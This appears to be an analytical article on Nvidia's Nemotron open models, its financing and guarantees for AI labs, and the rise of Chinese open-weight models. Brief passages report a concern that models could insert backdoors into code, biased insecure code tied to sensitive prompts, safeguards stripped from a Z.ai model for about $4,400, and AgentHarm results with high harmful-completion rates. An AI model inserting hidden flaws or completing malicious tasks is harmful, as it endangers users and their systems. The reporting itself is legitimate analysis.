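Nvidia's financial ties with the labs have grown quickly since 2025. That year it formed a partnership with OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, according to its November 2025 results. In the *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia named Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI among the model builders whose spending was driving its growth. In the following quarter's results, it announced an investment in Anthropic and the launch of Nemotron 3.

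Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) put Nvidia's spending on the shares of partners and customers at more than $70 billion in fiscal 2026. That figure is probably too high, because it appears to include $40.6 billion of marketable securities, which can include bonds as well as shares. In the first half of that year, Nvidia bought $14.1 billion of debt securities and only $1.2 billion of shares. The $17.5 billion it invested in private companies is a better estimate.

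Nvidia's investments then accelerated. In the first half of fiscal 2027, it bought $42.4 billion of shares, and its holdings in private companies more than doubled to $51.2 billion (Nvidia, 2026). Gains on shares made up about a sixth of its pre-tax profit. These figures include companies other than AI labs, but Gerut reports that Nvidia had announced nearly $50 billion of investments in frontier labs by August.

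Critics call such deals circular because a lab can spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips, which raises sales without new money from AI users. Kress replied that the labs have proven technology and fast-growing usage, and that only a shortage of computing limits them. She expected the labs to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in fiscal 2028. Based on Nvidia's forecast, that would be more than $170 billion, or over 30 times the average annual value of the $26 billion in cloud agreements.

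### The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus

Nvidia's largest commitment to a lab is a guarantee of up to $105 billion, announced on 17 August 2026. SB Energy, backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build and own a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI computing there and is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy (Nvidia, 2026).

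Data centre owners borrow against the rent they expect, and lenders worry about a young company's ability to pay for 20 years. With Nvidia's guarantee, they take less of that risk. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* explains what would happen if OpenAI failed to pay:

1. OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent.
2. SB Energy tries to find another tenant at the same price.
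3. If it can't, it tries to sell the site.
4. Nvidia covers the remaining shortfall, up to the limit.
5. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever it has paid out.

For example, if a building with a guaranteed value of $10 billion sold for $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. Nvidia can also choose other remedies, such as taking over the lease.

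Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* says its guarantee covers defined parts of the lease and power payments and a set value for the site. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) also describes it as covering lease and power payments. The Next Web's title therefore goes too far in saying that Nvidia is not backing the rent.

Nvidia estimates that each generation of its hardware on the site could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, the lower figure would yield $112 billion before research and other operating costs, slightly more than the most Nvidia could owe. But OpenAI is most likely to default if demand for AI computing falls, when new tenants would be scarce and Nvidia's chip sales would also suffer.

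Investors were uneasy in July after reports that Nvidia might guarantee about $250 billion, and the annual cost of insuring its debt against default for five years rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) links the deal to concerns about artificial demand for chips. Nvidia says the arrangement isn't circular because OpenAI will pay the lease. That is the plan, but OpenAI expects to pay partly with money it raises from investors, and Nvidia is one of the companies investing in AI labs.

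The guarantee takes effect in stages as buildings open from 2028 to 2030. Nvidia's guarantees to all partners could reach $118 billion, but the company had paid nothing under them by 25 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). In November, after Huang's departure, Kress said Nvidia would look closely at which companies it helped finance, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026).

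### Why Nvidia can do both

Nvidia earns most of its money from selling chips, regardless of which models run on them. If free models reduced the value of its nearly $50 billion of investments in AI labs by a tenth, it would lose nearly $5 billion, or about five days of gross profit at the rate for the quarter ending in October 2026.

Losing the labs as customers would cost Nvidia far more. Nvidia's defence of its investments offers a possible reason why free models haven't caused that loss so far. If the labs are limited by computing capacity, they already have more demand than they can serve, and a customer who moves to Nemotron frees capacity for another. If chips became plentiful and labs had to compete for every customer, free models would reduce the income that labs need to buy chips and, in OpenAI's case, to pay the rent that Nvidia has guaranteed.

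Nvidia therefore has a reason to want open models that are good enough to bring in new users but not so good that they ruin the labs. It doesn't fully control the outcome, because other developers also publish strong models, which businesses could still use for free if Nvidia stopped releasing its own.

### Where the products overlap

The press has described Nvidia's models as a challenge to its customers, but Malik limits this claim to business products. Nemotron competes more directly with some of these products than with others.

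| What Nvidia's customers offer | Closest Nemotron models | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications for consumers | None | None |
| Inexpensive models for routine business tasks | Nano, Lightning and Super | Direct |
| Leading models for the hardest work | Ultra | Small, because Ultra is much weaker |
| Open-weight models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS | Nano and Super | Direct, but neither company charges for the weights |

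A company that sorts thousands of support tickets a day could save money by replacing a paid model with Nemotron. There is little reason to switch for those that want the best available coding model, since Ultra scores far below even Meta's inexpensive Muse Ember on Artificial Analysis's newer index.

Many Nemotron users also want a model they can retrain and own, which the closed labs don't sell. Nvidia said in its August results that Japanese companies are building specialised models for their industries on Nemotron. Some of them might otherwise have paid OpenAI, but others would have chosen a different open model. Customers outside the largest cloud companies, including governments, smaller cloud providers and ordinary businesses, bring in nearly half of Nvidia's data centre revenue. These buyers are the most likely to want models they can retrain and own, so Nvidia has a commercial reason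 to serve them even if OpenAI loses some sales.

The overlap could grow. Nvidia was trying to develop the world's best open-source models, according to a report that appeared alongside The Information's *Why Google Is Overhauling Its AI Coding Team, OpenAI's Jalapeno Chip* (2026). The best open model may still be well behind the best closed ones. But if Nemotron 4 Super delivers the "frontier accuracy" Nvidia has promised for agent tasks, it will compete with some of the labs' most valuable products.

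### Whether customers have objected or left

No major customer is known to have complained publicly about Nemotron. Amazon, which develops its own models and AI chips, has expanded its support for Nemotron. It announced this alongside plans to install another 2 million Nvidia chips in 2027 and 2028, according to Peddie.

Some customers are reducing their dependence on Nvidia. OpenAI has its own chip, Jalapeno, and Google designs chips for its own models. In July, Google also gave Anthropic financial support similar to Nvidia's support for OpenAI. But customers have a strong reason to look for other chips whether or not Nvidia publishes models, because about three quarters of what they pay Nvidia is gross profit. News of Jalapeno came out in June, but in August OpenAI committed to a campus that will use Nvidia hardware almost exclusively, which suggests it isn't trying to punish Nvidia for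 Nemotron.

Nvidia's accounts show no loss of revenue either. The company reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. In the previous quarter, revenue from the largest cloud companies rose 13% from the quarter before. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) found little disruption even from Huang's resignation.

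These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand. Huang said in August that demand for the following year was much greater than supply. If a customer had cut its order in protest, Nvidia could have sold the chips to another buyer for the same revenue. A customer might also respond in ways that don't appear in the accounts, such as by telling Nvidia less about its future models. Nvidia would then depend even more on Nemotron to learn what hardware to build.

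### How far Nemotron ties users to Nvidia

Another interpretation is that Nemotron's real purpose is to keep developers on Nvidia hardware. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Catanzaro for Interconnects, said Nvidia has an obvious business reason to make sure open models and research work well with CUDA rather than with chips from rivals such as AMD. Catanzaro replied that Nvidia was not thinking about how to prevent competition, but was "very self-interested in staying engaged with the community".

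Nemotron 3 Super is loosely tied to Nvidia's chips. Anyone can download its 16-bit weights and adapt them to another company's chips, but much of its speed comes from NVFP4, a four-bit format that Nvidia's Blackwell chips process directly. A user of rival chips would have to convert the model to a different four-bit format, such as MXFP4, and check whether it lost accuracy. That takes some engineering work, but far less than training a new model.

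Nvidia also has a defensive motive, because open models that run on competitors' hardware could reduce its sales. It can make that less likely by publishing models designed around its own chips, though Nemotron users can still switch chips whenever the savings justify the effort. The Ohio agreement is much more restrictive, because OpenAI has agreed to use Nvidia hardware on the campus, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases.

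## Nemotron as an alternative to Chinese open models

Nemotron gives companies an American model that they can run and adapt themselves, but the best Chinese open-weight models are far more capable. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, also outranks Nemotron among American models. Nemotron competes better among mid-sized models, where Nemotron 3 Super has more downloads than its closest Chinese rival.

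### How Chinese developers took the lead

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) describes three periods in open-weight AI, in each of which one region accounted for more than half of all downloads. Europe led after ChatGPT appeared, with Mistral's models. The United States took over in 2024 with Meta's Llama 3, and Chinese models overtook Llama in 2025.

Chinese models led in quality before they led in use. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, DeepSeek V3 passed the best American open model in December 2024. DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model, the following month. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is probably too strong, because in June 2025 V3 and R1 together processed up to 75.6% of the open-model text Lambert and Brand counted on OpenRouter,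 a service that passes requests to many models.

DeepSeek made its name with a few very large models, while Alibaba released Qwen in many sizes. Developers began switching from Llama to Qwen 2.5 in late 2024, and Qwen3 sped up the switch from April 2025. Strong models from other Chinese companies followed that summer, and Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax became known for large mixture-of-experts models. By August 2026, Cloutier and colleagues judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do much of the programming and agent work that businesses pay Anthropic for.

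Meta pulled back from open models over the same period, releasing few in the year after Llama 4 came out in April 2025. Llama's share of open-model text on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning no Llama model was still among the ten most used.

### What the adoption figures count

| Measure | What it counts | Earlier Chinese share | Later Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
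| Cumulative downloads | Requests for model files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models | 29% (March 2025) | 56% (March 2026) |
| New derivatives | Newly published adaptations of a model, if downloaded more than five times | 10% (November 2023) | 70% (February 2026) |
| Tokens | Text processed through OpenRouter by each month's ten most used open models | 2.8% (late 2024) | 72.7% (January 2026) |

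Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European models. Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because a download is only a request for a file. An automated test may download the same small model thousands of times, while a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

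Tokens are a more direct measure of use, but OpenRouter handles only part of the market and its shares change quickly. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the tokens by January. All three measures moved in the same direction, so they are good evidence that Chinese models lead, but weaker evidence of how large the lead is.

### The American response

Nathan Lambert, the researcher who interviewed Catanzaro for Interconnects, launched the ATOM Project in August 2025. The name, short for American Truly Open Models, replaced his earlier "American DeepSeek Project", according to Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*. The project recommends that the United States maintain several labs that train open models on more than 10,000 leading chips. It argues that this would support basic research, win market share for American AI and make the country's technology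 more secure.

Nvidia could easily equip one such lab. At $3 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 chips for a year would cost about a twentieth of the average annual value of its $26 billion in cloud agreements.

The idea gained political support in 2026. In July, 25 technology companies published an open letter calling for an American open-model ecosystem, as Prior (2026) reported in *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

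On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes their findings on three of these companies.

| Company | Use of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls |
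| DoorDash | 25 Chinese model families in use, each costing at least $5,000 to run; replacing one of the models could take six months |
| Anysphere, maker of Cursor | Built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot |

Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, chose a Chinese base model for its main product, which became public only after an outside developer identified the model. The company is also a founding member of Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition.

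The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through the United States before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. In the report's foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they argue that models are even harder to trace because companies can adapt and rename them. They also warn that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

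The report makes 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The chairmen said Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Lambert and Brand's totals imply 62% for the year to March 2026, but those totals cover only about 1,500 prominent language models, and the chairmen may have counted every kind of model.

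### Cost, control and security

Companies use Chinese models mainly because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing and pay only for computing. Moonshot's own service charges half as much per token for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

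Running the weights locally also addresses the most obvious security concern. A model on Airbnb's American servers does not send customers' messages to Alibaba, and the chairmen accept that this greatly reduces the risk to user data. The comparison with Huawei is weaker too, because a downloaded model keeps working if its developer changes the terms for later versions, and DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

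Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, 2025) discusses a post by Lambert, who points out that outsiders cannot prove a model will never insert a backdoor into the code it writes, because the training data are secret. Many companies refuse to use Qwen and DeepSeek for this reason, even on their own computers. The House report cites research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a politically sensitive topic. This does not show that anyone planted the flaw, but ordinary tests could easily miss it. The risk is greater for a coding agent than for a program that summarises phone calls.

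Other parts of the chairmen's case have little to do with whether Airbnb should use Qwen. They report that removing most of the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model, at an estimated cost of $4,400, reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. An attacker could do this regardless of which models American businesses use, and could do the same to an American open-weight model.

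US agencies also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, in this case using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and train on them. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's progress to its own designs. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American labs strengthened their defences. That is weak evidence against distillation, because Moonshot could have collected data earlier or evaded the defences. The accusation concerns how Chinese companies compete, and a model trained this way is not necessarily less secure.

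Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the investigation politically driven and warned that it would raise American companies' costs. Global Times is a state newspaper with its own political purpose. But Roland Busch, chief executive of the German company Siemens, also saw "no disadvantages" in using Chinese open models to train its specialised AI, according to The News.

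Nemotron addresses some of these concerns better than others. Companies can inspect much of its training data, and an American developer controls future versions. But Super learned much of its agent work from Chinese models, and a bill of materials that covered teacher models would have to list those Chinese models.

### Nvidia's interest: Huawei chips and sales to China

Nvidia's interests only partly match those of the House chairmen. An American company that runs Qwen on rented servers is probably using Nvidia chips, so Nvidia can profit from Chinese models as well as from Nemotron. Strong open models that run well on Huawei's chips are a greater threat to Nvidia.

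To run a model quickly, engineers must write programs for a particular chip's memory, arithmetic circuits and network. DeepSeek has done this for Huawei's Ascend chips. In October it released DeepInfer, software that runs models on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it published the Ascend version it uses for its own customers. DeepSeek says Ascend 950 chips already run its V4.1 Flash model for users at large scale.

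凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives DeepSeek's figures for requests averaging 98,440 input tokens. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each then appeared at about 138 tokens per second. The server found 97.2% of the input in its cache, so the chips had to process only the remaining 2.8%. Each handled 26,030 new tokens per second, or, counting the cached ones,

26,030 / (1 − 0.972) = 930,000 tokens per second

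The results suggest that Ascend chips can serve agents, which resend long histories. But they come from DeepSeek and include no Nvidia chip for comparison, so they don't show that Huawei's chips are cheaper or faster than Nvidia's. Flash models are also built for low cost rather than the highest ability. With the published code, another company could now run the model on Ascend chips without repeating DeepSeek's engineering.

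Nemotron, which suits Nvidia's own chips, is one response to Chinese open models. In August Nvidia went further and agreed to pay $6 billion to license technology from Poolside, an AI start-up, and to hire more than 100 of its engineers. The aim was an open-weight model that could compete with DeepSeek and Kimi K3, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Nvidia’s $6b open-weight push highlights China’s AI pressure* (Tao, 2026). The $6 billion is in addition to the $26 billion in cloud agreements and is clearer evidence that Nvidia is spending on open models.

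Nvidia would also benefit from selling more chips in China, where US export controls limit its sales. Those sales would give Chinese developers a reason to keep writing software for Nvidia hardware. But they would also give Nemotron's Chinese competitors more computing power, which makes it harder to present Nvidia as simply the American side in a contest with China.

Washington is already suspicious of Nvidia's role. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, claims that $10 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

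### Nemotron against Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index when Moonshot launched it in October, while Nemotron 3 Ultra scores 12 on the newer version of the index. Small differences between the versions could affect the comparison but are unlikely to explain a 43-point gap. Only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored higher than Kimi at the time.

A second Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, makes it easier to compare models over time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used it to calculate, for each open model, how long before 3 December a closed model had first reached the same score.

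| Model | Score | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 177 days |

Raschka's comparison has no Nemotron score, but it ranks Ergo first among American open-weight models. The American position was worse before Ergo, when the House chairmen found that the best American open-weight model placed tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

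Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (송, 2026), and is much larger than any Nemotron model. At four bits each, its parameters take up 1.4 terabytes and would fill 18 H100 chips, while Super's fit on one. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi, about 7 and 11 times the median prices for Super. A company with simple, high-volume work may therefore not need Kimi, but it could choose the more capable Qwen3.5-122B instead of Super.

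Nvidia's openness may also help its rivals. Moonshot lists a design called "Stable LatentMoE" among the innovations in Kimi K3. Nvidia had publicly described its own LatentMoE months earlier, although the similar name alone does not prove that Moonshot built on it.

### Downloads of Nemotron and other Western models

Nemotron has far fewer total downloads than Qwen. By late March 2026, Nvidia had recorded 30.7 million downloads since August 2025, while Qwen's lifetime total was 942.1 million. DeepSeek is a fairer comparison, with 118 million since July 2025. OpenAI had 79 million over the same period, from only a handful of models.

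Super did much better within its size class. The table shows cumulative downloads after each model's release, as Lambert and Brand counted them.

| Model | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 379,000 | 3.1 million | 5.2 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 429,000 | 2.7 million | 6.5 million |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 165,000 | 1.5 million | 3.2 million |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 166,000 | 1.1 million | 3.0 million |
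| Qwen3.5-35B | 822,000 | 5.0 million | 12.7 million |

After 60 days, Super had 11 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model of its size had at the same age. It also had 60% more than Qwen3.5-122B, despite scoring lower. Its speed, its licence or Nvidia's publicity could each explain this. But the smaller Nano had less than a quarter of the downloads of a Qwen model of similar size.

American models were the most downloaded in four of the seven size classes in May 2026, two of them versions of Llama 3.1 and two GPT-OSS models. China's overall lead comes largely from very small models, although lifetime counts also favour older models such as Llama.

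Nemotron also competes with other Western models. Google's Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, outscored Super in June, and Google's models account for about a tenth of new derivatives. Mistral, Nvidia's main partner in the coalition, had 124 million lifetime downloads by January 2026, but Europe's share of new derivatives had fallen from 58% to 4% in two years. A buyer who only wants to avoid Chinese models has several choices, so Nemotron has to win on speed or on the data and recipes Nvidia publishes with it.

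### Jupiter-N and other national versions

Locai Labs, a British company, chose Super because of those data and recipes. It had built its previous model on a Chinese one, Qwen3-235B. Its *Jupiter-N* is a version of Super adapted to Britain and the Welsh language. In *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) explains that Super was chosen as the strongest fully open model of its size. Public institutions may need to check what a model was trained on. Drayson says all of Super's training datasets are public, but this overstates what Nvidia released.

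The work had four main parts:

1. **Welsh text.** Drayson took 37,500 examples from professional translations of laws and of debates in the Welsh parliament. A Qwen model translated another 20,000 chat examples into Welsh.
2. **Agent work.** Nvidia had published a large set of recorded terminal tasks. From 226,000 of these, Drayson kept the 30,000 that Super found most unfamiliar.
3. **Old skills.** To preserve what Super could already do, Drayson mixed in answers from the unmodified Super and some of Nvidia's original training examples.
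4. **Training.** Drayson used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional tables of numbers.

To measure unfamiliarity, Drayson had Super begin a response to each task and calculated the entropy of its predictions at each token:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th candidate among the 20 most likely tokens, rescaled so that the 20 add up to one. If Super gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 0.69, because the next token is more uncertain. Drayson averaged the entropy over 32 tokens and kept the tasks with the highest averages.

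Training took 9 hours and 15 minutes on eight H200 chips, or 74 chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, that is about $220, compared with an estimated $1.6 million for pretraining Super. The $220 excludes staff, trial runs and data generation, but the difference is large enough that a small country or company might adapt an existing model instead of training its own.

| Test | Super | Jupiter-N | Gain |
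|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge in Welsh | 56.0% | 61.3% | 21 of 400 questions |
| Elementary science in Welsh | 54.0% | 72.0% | 9 of 50 questions |
| Terminal use, medium difficulty | 43.6% | 52.7% | 5 of 55 tasks |
| School mathematics in English | 93.6% | 94.0% | 6 of 1,319 questions |

The model seems to have learned some Welsh without getting worse at mathematics, but the first three tests are so small that chance could explain part of the gains. Drayson also notes that the Welsh training text is mostly formal, that Welsh speakers have not reviewed the output extensively, and that nobody has tested the British cultural training on people.

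Drayson also tested how often Super carries out harmful tasks, a kind of safety result missing from Nvidia's technical report and model card. On AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks such as fraud and cyberattacks, Super had a harmful completion rate of 55.4% with reasoning on and 78.6% with it off. Jupiter-N did slightly better, at 53.8% and 73.4%. Drayson did not test a Chinese model, so the results don't show whether Super is safer than Qwen, but they do show that an American model won't necessarily refuse dangerous work.

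Developers are adapting Nemotron for other countries too. Drayson cites a 2024 project in which Nvidia researchers adapted a small Nemotron model to Hindi by further pretraining it on real and synthetic text. India's Sarvam has since joined the coalition, and Japanese companies are building industry models on Nemotron. Developers can also adapt Chinese models in this way, as Locai did earlier with Qwen, so Nvidia will have to keep its models competitive to hold on to these users.
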